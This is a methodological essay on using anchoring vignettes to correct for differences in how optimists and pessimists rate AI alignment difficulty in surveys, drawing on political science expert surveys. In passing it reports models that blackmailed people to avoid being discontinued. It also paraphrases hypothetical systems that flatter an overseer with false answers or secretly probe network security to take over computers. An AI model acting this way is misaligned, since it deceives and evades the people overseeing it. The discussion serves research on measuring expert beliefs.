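The remaining checks use only the survey's own data. Analysts can see whether respondents put the vignettes in the same order, but the English study shows that vignette equivalence can fail even when nearly everyone does. They can also test whether optimists and pessimists perceive the same distances between vignettes. If the distances differ, vignette equivalence has failed, though it can also fail when they match.

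An example with invented numbers shows why. Three vignettes have difficulties of 3, 5 and 7, and an optimist with thresholds of 2, 4, 6 and 8 rates them 2, 3 and 4. These two respondents both rate them 3, 4 and 5:

| Respondent | Perceived difficulty of the vignettes | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Sees every case as harder | 4.5, 6.5, 8.5 | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| Uses lower thresholds | 3, 5, 7 | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 |

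The first respondent violates vignette equivalence and the second does not, but the distances between the vignettes are 2 for both, so no analysis of these ratings can distinguish the two respondents.

Lin and Lee's measure could compare optimists with pessimists instead of countries, but it would have a similar weakness. Pessimists might see more difficulty in every vignette and also need more difficulty before ticking "much harder". If these two differences cancelled out, the groups' ratings would match and R would be close to 0.

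Response consistency is even harder to check from survey answers alone. Bago d'Uva and colleagues could test it because they also had memory test results and walking speeds. Van Soest and colleagues explain that an analyst who has only self-ratings and vignette ratings must assume response consistency to separate people's actual levels from their thresholds. If pessimists tick "much harder" more readily for the real problem than for the vignettes, their corrected ratings will look the same as those of people who believe alignment is harder. Interviews might reveal that someone applies different standards to the two, but respondents may not notice they are doing this, and those who do it deliberately may not say so.

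## What happened when experts rated shared scenarios?

Researchers have no objective test of alignment difficulty, but political science surveys show how experts rate shared, invented cases. In the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, political scientists place the parties of the country they study on scales such as economic left to right, from 0 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right). Because experts on different countries rate different parties, we can't tell from the ratings alone whether a 4 in Britain means the same as a 4 in Greece. Since 2010, the survey has therefore also asked experts to place the same three invented parties.

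*A Global Scale of Economic Left-Right Party Positions* (de la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) combined recent surveys from Europe, the Americas, Israel and Australia to compare 434 parties in 48 countries. The invented left-wing party "supports a strong role for government in redistributing wealth, protecting jobs, and regulating business". The centrist one "advocates welfare policies within a market economy", and the right-wing one "believes in small government".

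Of the 735 experts, 53 skipped the invented parties, and only 8 put them in the wrong order. De la Cerda and colleagues dropped both groups, along with another 8 experts who had placed too few parties, and analysed the other 666. They assumed that anyone who misordered the parties had misunderstood the scale. That assumption is reasonable for a left-right scale, but an alignment researcher with unusual views might have a good reason for ranking the vignettes differently.

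### Recovering a position from a rating

In 1977, the political scientists John Aldrich and Richard McKelvey published the model behind this correction. Hare and colleagues applied the same model to American voters' ratings of politicians. Here, experts rate parties instead, and each rating equals the expert's shift, plus their stretch times the party's true position, plus error.

The analyst observes only the ratings, so the model estimates the positions, shifts and stretches together, as the combination that best reproduces those ratings. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, and De la Cerda and colleagues set them by holding the left-wing invented party near −1.25 and the right-wing one near 1.25.

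The original method needs every expert to rate every party, which Chapel Hill experts do not do. De la Cerda and colleagues use a Bayesian version, which starts with a range of possible values for each unknown and narrows it using whatever ratings exist. British and Greek experts rate no real parties in common, but both rated the three invented ones, which is enough to put all the parties on one scale. The Bayesian version also gives a margin of error for each position.

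The model can place respondents as well as parties. As Bakker, Jolly and colleagues (2014), in *The European Common Space*, explain, it gives each respondent a formula for converting ratings into positions. If respondents also rate themselves, the same formula converts that answer:

own position = (self-rating − shift) / stretch

In an alignment survey, the rating of alignment would take the place of the self-rating. Suppose three vignettes have positions of −1, 0 and 1, and two respondents, E and F, rate them on a slider from 0 to 100 (all these numbers are invented):

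| Respondent | Vignette ratings | Shift | Stretch | Rating of alignment | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 40, 55, 85 | 60 | 22.5 | 78 | 0.80 |
| F | 20, 50, 65 | 45 | 22.5 | 70 | 1.11 |

The shift and stretch come from the straight line that best fits each respondent's vignette ratings. Here the shift is the average of the three ratings and the stretch is half the distance between the outer two. E gives alignment the higher rating, but F is more pessimistic after adjusting for shift and stretch.

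This result is fragile. If each rating contains a random error of about 5 points, each position will typically be off by about 0.3, which is as large as the difference between E and F. Bakker and colleagues note that their related technique estimates parties better than it estimates experts, and that this was not a problem because they were studying parties. An alignment survey would be about its respondents, so it would need more vignettes per person or could only compare groups.

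One remedy is a hierarchical version of the model, which assumes that experts' shifts and stretches cluster around a common average and pulls extreme estimates towards it. This makes the estimates less sensitive to random error, but it can also hide real differences in how experts use the scale. De la Cerda and colleagues chose the non-hierarchical version because they wanted to avoid hiding such differences.

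### How much the correction changed

The correction changed the parties' positions little. Raw and corrected positions correlated at 0.992. On a scale from 0 to 1, parties moved by 0.022 on average and by 0.099 at most.

De la Cerda and colleagues did find regional differences in how experts placed parties. Latin American experts placed them too far to the right by about 11% of a standard deviation of party positions, and North American experts placed them too far to the left by about 17%. These errors add up in a comparison between the two regions, which could be wrong by more than a quarter of a standard deviation. Israeli experts spread parties out the most, with an average stretch of 1.17, and Australian experts the least, with 0.95.

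Experts' own politics also slightly affected their ratings. The further right an expert was, the further left they tended to place parties, the same pattern described earlier for American voters. The predicted difference in shift between experts at opposite ends of the political spectrum was 0.15, or about 19% of a standard deviation of party positions. This is the study's most relevant result for alignment because it links how experts use the scale to their own views on the subject.

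Earlier Chapel Hill studies covered only Europe. *Anchoring the Experts* (2014) found limited evidence that experts in different countries used the economic scale differently. In *The European Common Space*, which used the same 2010 survey, about 89% of experts put the invented parties in the expected order. The exception was Greece, where experts on average saw no difference between the moderately and strongly right-wing parties. Bakker and colleagues dropped Greece from the analysis and concluded from the consistent order that vignette equivalence held in the other countries. The English health study showed that a consistent order is not enough to establish equivalence.

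The economy may be an easy subject, because experts have long used "left" and "right" to describe it. In *Analyzing the Cross-National Comparability of Party Positions*, Bakker, Jolly and Polk (2022) looked at two other subjects, using 333 experts and 249 European parties: a cultural scale running from libertarian to traditional views, and support for European integration. They expected experts to disagree more about the cultural scale, because its content varies from country to country.

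Raw and corrected positions again correlated at 0.97 to 0.99. But the correction changed the parties' rank order most for European integration and least for the cultural scale, the opposite of what one would expect if complicated concepts always made experts differ more in how they used the scale. Some parties still moved far in the ranking, especially Christian Democrats, because experts had placed them as more pro-European than the experts' ratings of the invented parties justified. Bakker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the Christian Democrats' historical role in building the European Union influenced the experts. Alignment's reputation as a hard problem could similarly influence respondents' ratings of its difficulty.

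### A centrist party on both sides of the Atlantic

Struthers, Hare and Bakker (2019), in *Bridging the Pond*, compared experts on American politics with experts on British, French and German politics who lived in the United States. Both groups rated three invented parties on the economic scale:

| Invented party | Experts on the United States | Experts on the three European countries |
|---|---|---|
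| Redistribution and active regulation | 2.5 | 1.8 to 2.0 |
| Welfare state, but private property and limited state intervention | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| Small government and low taxes | 7.9 | 8.0 to 8.2 |

The groups nearly agreed about the small-government party but differed by more than a point about the centrist one. A shift and a stretch cannot explain this, because if they accounted for the American experts' ratings of the two outer parties, those experts would have placed the centrist party at about 5, not 3.6.

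The description mixes left-wing and right-wing elements, so the experts on American politics may have paid more attention to the support for a welfare state, and the others to the limits on the state. That would violate vignette equivalence. Or both groups may have read the description the same way but spaced the numbers in the middle of the scale differently. A model with a separate threshold for each category could fit the difference in ratings, but it would then attribute the difference to scale use even if the experts had read the description differently.

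The wording alone probably didn't cause this difference. The later survey by de la Cerda and colleagues described the centrist party differently, and North American experts again placed it much further left than other experts did. A vignette about alignment could easily be mixed in the same way, as the one about the coding assistant is.

The transatlantic study had only 36 experts in its main analysis of economic scale use. In simulations by Struthers and colleagues, a survey of this size detected a one-point difference for the centrist party about 92% of the time, but a half-point difference only 47% of the time. The study could therefore have missed smaller disagreements about the other two parties.

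The experts on European politics also placed real American parties, which gave Struthers and colleagues a second way to connect ratings from the two continents. The researchers were optimistic about this approach, which relies on people who know both party systems well. It helps when experts rate different things, but in an alignment survey everyone already rates the same thing. The analyst still needs a case whose difficulty optimists and pessimists agree on.

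### Vignettes at the boundaries between categories

V-Dem, the project in which experts rate countries, has included vignettes in its surveys since 2016. According to *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026), the first round had 116 vignettes for 31 questions, and 599 experts from 94 countries took part. Later rounds extended the vignettes to almost every question that V-Dem's country experts answer. The vignettes describe imaginary countries without naming a place or a year, so experts can rate them without specialist knowledge.

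Chapel Hill's model treats ratings as points on a line, which suits an eleven-point scale. V-Dem's questions usually have a few categories described in words, so its model uses the same threshold rule as King and colleagues, with a country's true value *z* in place of a respondent's own level. Each expert *r* has their own thresholds, τᵣ, and their own typical size of error, σᵣ. According to Pemstein and colleagues, the probability that this expert ticks category *k* is

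P(k) = F[(τᵣ(k) − z) / σᵣ] − F[(τᵣ(k−1) − z) / σᵣ]

where F(x) is the probability that an error, measured in units of σᵣ, is less than x. When σᵣ is small, the expert almost always ticks the category that contains *z*. When it is large, the rating says little about the country.

V-Dem cannot estimate all these thresholds accurately from the ratings alone, so it assumes that experts' thresholds cluster around an average for their country, and that the countries' averages cluster around a world average. The estimated thresholds for an expert who gave few ratings are close to the country's average, and more ratings can move them further away. Analysts of a survey of alignment researchers could make a similar assumption about people in the same field or organisation.

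V-Dem's team tries to write vignettes near the boundaries between categories, because these reveal the most about raters' thresholds. Of the invented respondents from earlier, A starts to call a problem "harder" at a difficulty of 6, and B at 4. Both rate a vignette with a difficulty of 9 "much harder", which shows only that their top thresholds are below 9. If the difficulty is 5, A answers "as hard" and B answers "harder", which shows that they place the boundary between those two categories differently.

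V-Dem describes its categories, so vignette writers have some idea where the boundaries are. In the question about political killings, for example, one category is for killings that occur in a few isolated cases and the next is for none. The categories in the 2023 alignment survey, such as "harder" than other problems in AI, are much less specific, so writers would probably have to test many vignettes to find those that divide respondents usefully.

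V-Dem had too many questions to test its vignettes before using them, so it checks them after each round. In 2018 it replaced the worst-performing vignettes, about a fifth of the total. Pemstein and colleagues judge performance mainly by whether experts put the vignettes for a question in a consistent order. This test identifies confusing vignettes, but a consistent order does not establish vignette equivalence.

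Experts seem willing to rate vignettes. The task is voluntary in V-Dem, and often close to 80% of returning experts have done it. That rate excludes experts who had already left the project, and it might be lower in a one-off survey of people with no commitment to it. V-Dem keeps the task short by giving each volunteer vignettes for a random subset of questions, typically 20% of those in the surveys they completed.

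Coppedge and colleagues report that V-Dem's data do well in validation tests. That result can't be attributed to the vignettes alone, because V-Dem also has other ways to correct for differences in how experts use the scale. For example, about 600 of its experts have rated a second country over a long period, which lets the model compare them with that country's own experts.

### One true value or many beliefs

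If an analyst entered alignment as one more country in V-Dem's model, or as one more party in Chapel Hill's, the model would count optimism and pessimism as error.

Suppose 500 pessimists believe the difficulty is 7 and 500 optimists believe it is 5. All of them have thresholds of 2, 4, 6 and 8 and give every vignette the same ratings, so there is no differential scale use to correct. The pessimists rate alignment "harder" and the optimists rate it "as hard". V-Dem's model would estimate that the true difficulty is close to 6, the threshold between those two ratings, and would attribute the split to small errors that pushed half the respondents above it and half below. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error would be narrow, even though nobody in the survey believes the estimated value.

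Asking more questions about alignment would not solve this. If pessimists gave higher ratings on every question, random error would become an unlikely explanation, but the model could still explain the ratings by estimating lower thresholds for pessimists. It estimates thresholds from all of an expert's ratings and treats vignettes as ordinary observations, so ratings of alignment would also influence the thresholds. A real difference in belief could then look like a difference in scale use.

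*The European Common Space* reports that experts in the Chapel Hill data placed the far-right British National Party and the Austrian Freedom Party everywhere from 0 to 10 on the economic scale. The corrected scale put both near the middle, with large margins of error. That may be a sensible summary of an ambiguous party, but if optimists and pessimists were as divided over alignment, a position in the middle would hide the disagreement that the survey was meant to find.

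The model therefore needs a separate believed difficulty, dᵢ, for each respondent, while each vignette keeps a single level for everyone. The resulting model is close to CHOPIT, the statistical correction described earlier, but it estimates each person's beliefs and thresholds instead of predicting them from traits. In the example, it would now correctly place the pessimists' beliefs between 6 and 8 and the optimists' between 4 and 6. The equivalent change needed in the Aldrich–McKelvey model is to enter the rating of alignment as a self-placement instead of a party placement.

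The drawback of giving each respondent their own dᵢ is that their rating of alignment can no longer help estimate their thresholds, because some value of dᵢ will fit the rating whatever the thresholds are. V-Dem can learn about an expert from ratings of many real years as well as from vignettes. An alignment survey with one main question would have only the vignettes, so their quality would matter even more.

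If the model assumes that everyone's beliefs cluster around one average, it will pull its estimates for optimists and pessimists towards each other, especially when each person has rated only a few vignettes. Giving each group, such as researchers at safety organisations, its own average avoids most of this problem.

### From left and right to alignment difficulty

A correlation of 0.992 does not show that experts use scales similarly enough to make vignettes unnecessary, because it compares averages for hundreds of very different parties, and averaging hides much of the variation between experts. The figures that de la Cerda and colleagues report for experts within the same region imply that these experts' shifts have a standard deviation of about 0.23. With about 14 experts per country, averaging reduces this to about 0.06. Party positions have a standard deviation of 0.81, so differences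 of this size would still leave a correlation above 0.99.

Averaging doesn't help when comparing two individual experts. Their shifts alone would typically make their ratings of the same party differ by about 0.3, or 40% of a standard deviation of party positions. Some of this gap is random error in estimating the shifts, but it still shows that a near-perfect correlation can occur alongside large differences between individuals. The result therefore gives little support to comparing one alignment researcher's "harder" with another's.

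The Chapel Hill results are more encouraging for comparisons between groups, because region and political views had fairly small effects on how experts used the scale. If working at a safety organisation has a similarly small effect, a large gap between safety researchers and other AI researchers would remain after correcting for differences in scale use, though a small gap might not.

There are two reasons to expect more trouble with alignment than with the economic scale. De la Cerda and colleagues found larger corrections for parties whose position experts disagreed about, and researchers disagree widely about alignment. The economic scale also covers familiar topics such as taxes and regulation, while "harder than other problems in AI" depends on which problems a respondent has in mind.

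Results for one concept also carry over poorly to others. Lin and Lee's proposed measure of differences between countries, R, was 0.011 for Chapel Hill experts' ratings of the invented parties, 0.054 for a study of how Africans rate democracy, and 0.903 for political influence in China and Mexico. The range is too wide to predict where alignment difficulty would fall.

An alignment survey would also have different respondents. V-Dem avoids recruiting spokespeople for a party or ideological tendency, and Chapel Hill's respondents are academics who study parties. An alignment survey could not exclude researchers who have publicly argued that the problem is hard or easy, because they are among the people whose ratings it most needs to compare. It would therefore probably match the left–right result at best.

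## Can optimists and pessimists see the same difficulty in one scenario?

If pessimists see more difficulty in a vignette than optimists do, the correction erases part of the real disagreement between them. King and colleagues assume that any differences in how respondents perceive a vignette are random and so "independent of the characteristic being measured". This assumption probably fails for alignment, because people draw on their beliefs about alignment when they read about any AI system.

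### How much disagreement the correction removes

Suppose pessimists believe alignment is harder than optimists do by an amount b, and they also see more difficulty in every vignette, by a fraction L of b. L stands for leakage, the share of their extra pessimism that leaks into the vignettes. Suppose too that the pessimists' thresholds are higher by an amount g, which makes all their ratings look lower. On the underlying difficulty scale, the ratings then show these gaps between pessimists and optimists:

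gap for alignment = b − g

gap for the vignettes = Lb − g

The correction treats the whole gap for the vignettes as a difference in scale use and subtracts it:

corrected gap = (b − g) − (Lb − g) = (1 − L)b

The threshold difference g cancels out, as it should, but the correction also removes Lb, which is real disagreement. If the true gap is 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, the results are:

| Leakage (L) | Corrected gap |
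|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |

The recode, which compares each main rating with the same person's vignette ratings, fails in the same way. For example, an optimist might believe the difficulty is 5 and a pessimist might believe it is 7, both with thresholds of 2, 4, 6 and 8. The optimist sees three vignettes at 3, 5 and 7, rates them 2, 3 and 4, and rates alignment 3, level with the middle vignette. With L = 1, the pessimist sees the same vignettes at 5, 7 and 9, rates them 3, 4 and 5, and rates alignment 4, which is also level with the middle vignette. The recode therefore gives both people the same value, which hides a disagreement that their raw ratings showed correctly.

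The size of the error is g, the threshold difference, without correction and Lb with it, so correcting helps only if Lb is smaller than g. The figures from online workers and American voters suggested that g might be around 0.4 to 0.6 for groups like these. If the true gap, b, is 2, correcting would then help only if L were below about 0.2 to 0.3.

A larger sample doesn't reduce this error, and neither do extra vignettes if they all leak equally. A survey with two kinds of vignette could show which kind leaks more, but not how large L is for either kind. Thresholds affect both kinds equally, so if pessimists' ratings exceed optimists' by more on one kind, that kind has the larger L.

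### Scenarios that describe an AI system

Descriptions of AI systems are the most obvious vignettes to write, but a rater's optimism or pessimism probably affects how difficult these seem more than it does for any other kind. *Alignment is not solved* contains a real case that would make a natural vignette. In tests in early 2025, most of the models Leike discusses were willing to blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. Anthropic added some training data aimed at this kind of behaviour, and it fell to almost zero in the company's later models, which Leike finds encouraging.

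Hubinger draws a more cautious lesson from the same period in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. The models wrote out their bad reasons before answering, and he expects more capable models to hide such reasons better. To rate how hard it was to align the models in this story, a respondent would have to decide whether "almost zero" meant that the problem had gone, and their decision would depend on their own theory.

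People have drawn very different conclusions from recent progress. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. Greenblatt told Transformer that some methods had worked better than he expected, but that much would start to break down once models became far more capable than people.

Sammy Martin organised scenarios of this kind into a scale in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023). Each level is a possible world, defined by the technique that would be enough to align AI powerful enough to transform society:

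| Level | What is enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training without clearly bad goals |
| 2 | Training on people's feedback about the system's behaviour |
| 3 | Adding feedback from AI that simulates human judgement |
| 4 | Using AI to help people supervise work they could not check alone |
| 5 | Also using AI to research better ways of supervising |
| 6 | Also inspecting the system's internal processes for signs of deception |
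| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems, to learn how misalignment arises |
| 8 | Theory worked out in advance, because experiments are useless or unsafe |
| 9 | Replacing deep learning, the basis of current AI, with something new |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

The scale helps people explain where they disagree, but its levels would make poor vignettes as they stand because each level is a possible answer to the main question. A respondent who thinks level 2 describes the real world would, in rating that level, be rating the difficulty of alignment a second time. A respondent who thinks level 8 describes the real world would have to rate level 2 as an imaginary world in which their main argument is wrong.

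The levels also specify a technique but not how hard it is to develop. Martin writes that he does not know how technically difficult each one will be. He suspects a big jump between levels 5 and 6, but also thinks inspecting a system's internal processes might be much easier than getting AI-assisted supervision to work. An optimist who expects AI to do most of the theoretical research could think level 8 will take a few years, while a pessimist could think it will take a century. People could also disagree about the order of the top levels. Most levels build on the ones below, but level 9 abandons deep learning, so someone who thinks deep learning is a dead end might consider level 9 easier than level 8.

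Martin revisited the scale in *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), which distinguishes two factors that each level combines. The first is how ambitious a job an aligned system must do to reduce the overall risk from AI, from improving cyber defence to building self-replicating nanotechnology. The second is how complex the training feedback must be for the system to do that job as intended. The article keeps the factors together, despite a suggestion to plot them separately, because views on them tend to fall into two camps. People who think the feedback must be very complex usually also think the job must be very ambitious.

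That correlation is a problem for vignettes because, if a story specifies only the feedback, optimists will tend to imagine a modest job and pessimists an enormous one, so the two groups will rate different cases.

The 2024 article also includes short stories that look more like vignettes. An AI system called Helper is superhumanly good at forecasting, but when someone asks about a policy whose effects nobody can check yet, it gives the false answer its overseer prefers. Another system, Planner, produces excellent factory schedules while secretly studying the factory's network security, and waits until it is certain it can take over more computers. The stories make clear what the systems are doing wrong but leave out how much work it took to fix them, so respondents would have to guess. An optimist might think routine monitoring would expose Planner within a week, while a pessimist might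 take its patience as a sign that no monitoring would expose it.

### Famous problems

Famous problems can serve as reference points that don't depend on a theory of alignment, because they don't involve AI systems. Chris Olah's graph, which Hubinger uses, has five labels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Martin describes Olah's scale as an informal measure of the overall difficulty of alignment.

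But readers disagree about what the labels measure. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, an essay from around the end of 2025, argues that this level of difficulty could still be fatal. Its main example is Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes in 1769 and allegedly crashed it into a wall. Engineers could learn from such accidents, but the developers of a superintelligence might not get a second attempt.

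Several commenters understood the label "steam engine" differently, so they would be rating different things. One thought it meant a total amount of effort and suggested that the graph's horizontal axis could roughly be person-hours. Another thought it meant a world where developers do not have to succeed on the first try. A third thought it meant that current methods of training and testing would keep working all the way to superintelligence.

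Measuring the problems by effort even changes their order. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) gives rough estimates, most of them made by AI models:

| Problem | Person-years of work | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | 15,000–30,000 | About 200 years |
| Rocketry, up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 | 55 years |
| AI safety and alignment, so far | 3,600–27,000 | 25 years |

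The essay guesses that P versus NP will take between 6,000 and 60,000 person-years in total. That would put it in the same range as steam engine safety and far below Apollo, although Olah's graph places it above both. The essay argues that, beyond Apollo, the graph no longer measures effort but how much a problem needs a new way of thinking, which money and extra people cannot easily supply. The totals also depend heavily on what one counts. Boiler inspectors account for about two thirds of the work on steam engine safety, so someone who thinks of James Watt instead will picture a much smaller problem.

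Experts also disagree about how hard individual problems are. On 25 November 2026, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". Eight days later, Lance Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

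Aaronson and Fortnow both know P versus NP well, and each has a reason for his view. OpenAI's AI had just proved that multiplying large matrices requires more than a certain amount of work, and Aaronson had never expected that to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. The day before, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, he had described AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of the problem that researchers had regarded as a warm-up since the late 1970s. Fortnow replies, in effect, that a proof of P ≠ NP would have to rule out every possible efficient algorithm, and that nobody has a good approach. He compares using language models on the problem to having many cavemen work together to reach the moon. If the two rated P versus NP in a survey, a difference between their ratings could come entirely from their beliefs, but the correction would attribute it to their thresholds.

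Beliefs about P versus NP now also depend on beliefs about AI, which can raise or lower ratings of alignment difficulty. Someone who expects AI to become an excellent researcher may think it will make both problems easier. Someone else may expect AI to settle P versus NP quickly and conclude that alignment is harder because so little time is left. If pessimists mostly reason the second way, they will see less difficulty in the vignette than optimists do, and L will be negative. If L is −0.5 and the true gap is 2, the corrected gap is 3, so the correction exaggerates the disagreement.

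Famous problems have also become unstable anchors because AI keeps solving them. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI solved a problem about fluid motion that, like P versus NP, was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In October OpenAI released 372 results at once. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes one of them, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Aaronson's wife had worked towards for as long as he had known her.

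In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Bill Gasarch, Fortnow's co-blogger, reviewed his forecasts for that conjecture. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011. In January 2026 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years, but it took months. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls a dinner in November at which someone asked whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years away, and he woke up the next morning to news of one.

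Changes in how hard a vignette seems would distort the results of any survey that AI Impacts or others repeated over the years. Suppose a respondent always believes that alignment's difficulty is 8, but lowers their estimate for the Riemann hypothesis from 9 to 6 after it is proved. On a fine enough scale, their corrected rating would move from below that vignette to above it, and they would appear to have become more pessimistic about alignment. Other respondents might keep their estimate at 9 because generations of mathematicians had failed to find a proof. The name of a famous problem does not specify whether respondents should rate its difficulty for people working alone or for people with the latest AI.

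### Accounts of a finished effort

A vignette can avoid much of this by describing an effort that is already over. It would state how many people worked on a problem, how long they took, how many approaches failed and how the effort ended. Respondents would only have to choose a rating for that level of difficulty, without predicting anything. This follows King and colleagues' advice to describe only the level of the thing being measured, in clear and concrete language.

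The choice also defines what the survey measures. King and colleagues point out that their questions about political influence measured exactly the concept their vignettes defined, which was at best one dimension of the wider idea. If the vignettes described finished efforts, "difficulty" would mean the work needed to reach a solution. Researchers who want to measure something else, such as the chance that people fail to solve alignment in time, would need a different set of vignettes.

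Here are four invented drafts, from easy to nearly impossible:

| Name | Draft vignette |
|---|---|
| Six weeks | *Four engineers set out to stop an AI system from skipping parts of its instructions. Their first approach worked. It took six weeks.* |
| Four years | *A hundred researchers set out to make an AI system admit its mistakes. Three approaches failed before one worked. It took four years.* |
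| Twenty-five years | *Three thousand researchers set out to stop AI systems from misleading the people who checked their work. Thirty approaches failed before one worked, and it relied on a theory that nobody had at the start. It took 25 years.* |
| Seventy years | *Sixty thousand researchers set out to make AI systems safe to leave unsupervised. Three hundred approaches failed before one worked. It took 70 years.* |

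The word "worked" is the weak point of the six-week story, because a pessimist may suspect that the system still skips instructions when nobody is looking, just as they might suspect the coding assistant of better concealment. All four stories therefore need a sentence stating that the solution later proved complete. Readers could also attribute the six weeks to brilliant engineers or good luck, which would add a second dimension to their ratings. Hindsight makes a first-time success look obvious, even if the engineers had expected to spend a year on it. These last two problems probably matter little here, because most people would choose one of the lowest categories anyway. For the same reason, the story is of little use for finding where people start to say "harder".

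In the four-year story, respondents' theories about alignment can affect how they interpret the goal. Making a system admit mistakes is a modest task if people can check its work, but a very difficult one if they can't. Optimists and pessimists may imagine different systems, so it is safer to replace the goal with "a problem in getting an AI system to do what its developers intended". Respondents may also disagree about whether a hundred people working for four years is a lot. A university researcher might call it a huge effort, while someone at a large AI company might call it routine. If both picture the same amount of work, they differ in their thresholds, which is what the vignette should detect. Hindsight may also affect ratings, because three failures can look like ordinary steps towards an answer once the reader knows that the fourth approach succeeded.

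The twenty-five-year story has a more obvious fault. Its missing theory introduces the dimension that separates P versus NP from Apollo. People who place alignment at Martin's level 8 may rate the story higher because the missing theory matches their own view. The story also relies on hindsight, since no one could know the theory was necessary until the solution arrived. The remedy is to delete the theory. The goal of stopping systems from misleading their checkers should also be deleted, because it would remind pessimists of their worries about deception.

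The seventy-year story is the hardest to repair. Respondents will wonder whether the researchers had help from AI. If they did, the headcount could greatly understate the true amount of work, by an amount that depends on what each respondent believes about AI. The stories should therefore specify that people did the work without AI, even though this makes them less realistic. The headcount may also reflect money and political will, not just difficulty. Apollo employed so many people partly because the United States government was in a hurry.

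Hindsight is a particular problem here because the story ends in success, and some respondents will refuse to call a solved problem nearly impossible. Having the researchers give up would avoid this, but respondents would then have to guess how close the researchers had come, and their own theories would affect their ratings again. It seems better to keep the success and accept that some people, including anyone who thinks alignment is impossible, will consider alignment harder than the problem in the top vignette.

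With these changes, all four stories can use the same wording: *Working without AI assistance, [number] researchers solved a problem in getting an AI system to do what its developers intended. They took [time], and [number] approaches failed before one worked. Later experience established beyond doubt that the solution was complete.* In the six-week story, the second sentence would end "and their first approach worked".

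| Name | Researchers | Failed approaches | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 4 | 0 | About 0.5 |
| Four years | 100 | 3 | 400 |
| Twenty-five years | 3,000 | 30 | 75,000 |
| Seventy years | 60,000 | 300 | 4.2 million |

Headcount, time and failures increase together, so respondents should put the stories in the same order whichever factor they consider most important. They could still disagree about how far apart the stories are. The 70-year story lasts less than three times as long as the 25-year one but involves 56 times as many person-years.

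The range of the stories seems wide enough to be useful. The top story requires slightly more work than the estimate for rocketry up to Apollo. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* guesses that alignment is 10% to 20% done, with a central estimate of about 10,000 person-years of work so far. This implies a total of 50,000 to 100,000 person-years, close to the twenty-five-year story. Someone with a very different view could still place alignment well above or below that story.

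The repaired stories should have a much lower L than descriptions of systems, because raters have to fill in so little from their own theories of alignment. Nobody has tested this. If L were 0.1, a true gap of 2 would become 1.8, and the correction would be worth making even for a threshold difference of 0.4.

### Does "hard" mean the same for an open problem?

Removing the details that cause leakage also makes the vignettes less like the alignment problem. That threatens response consistency, the assumption that people use the same thresholds to rate the vignettes and the problem itself. To protect it, King and colleagues recommend making the person in a vignette seem just like the respondent in every way except the level being measured. The equivalent here would be a story that resembles alignment in everything except difficulty. It would have to include the capable system and the danger,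 which are the details that optimists and pessimists interpret differently.

Stakes are the most serious difference. In the seventy-year story, three hundred approaches fail and the researchers carry on. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* assumes that one failure with a superintelligence could kill everyone. A respondent who agrees might expect alignment to take no more work than the four-year story but still tick "much harder", because the work has to succeed the first time. Transformer quotes Garriga-Alonso's opposite view, that alignment is easier than expected because people can fail many times and learn from their mistakes.

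Some of this is a difference in belief, since being unable to test a solution safely can make it harder to find. But a respondent can also use "hard" to mean "dangerous to get wrong". They would then need less difficulty before choosing "much harder" for alignment than for a harmless story, and pessimists may do this more than optimists because they think the danger is greater. Let s be the extra amount by which pessimists lower their thresholds for the main question. The corrected gap becomes:

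corrected gap = (1 − L)b + s

With b = 2, L = 0.5 and s = 1, the corrected gap is 2, which is correct only because the two errors cancel. With L = 0 and s = 1, the corrected gap is 3, so reducing leakage alone would make the result less accurate. A plausible corrected gap is therefore not evidence that either assumption holds.

Hindsight may also change the thresholds. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* notes that a steam engine sounds easy to people today, although making it safe took two centuries and a new branch of physics. People may be reluctant to call any finished problem hard. If optimists and pessimists are equally reluctant, the effect cancels out when an analyst compares the two groups. It would still distort a claim such as "most researchers think alignment is harder than the twenty-five-year story", because everyone would be rating the story too low.

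Uncertainty is another difference between a finished effort and an open problem. A story states exactly how much work the solution took, but nobody knows how much alignment will take. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* illustrates several views as curves showing how likely each of the ten difficulty levels is. One curve has two peaks, representing researchers who think alignment will probably be either fairly easy or extremely hard.

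Suppose two respondents both give even odds that alignment will resemble the four-year story or the seventy-year story. One goes by the average amount of work, about 2.1 million person-years, and ticks "much harder". The other thinks the two cases balance out and ticks "as hard". They hold the same belief and may rate every vignette identically, so the correction cannot remove the difference between their answers.

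Clearer instructions could reduce some of these problems. The main question could ask respondents to rate only the work needed to reach a solution and to ignore how bad a failure would be. Researchers could check whether respondents follow this instruction by adding a sentence to the stories for a random half of them, saying that an undetected mistake would have killed millions of people. If that half rated the same amount of work as harder, respondents would still be using "hard" partly to mean "dangerous", and the harmless stories would be a poor guide to what they mean when they call alignment hard.

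## How should a survey of alignment researchers use vignettes?

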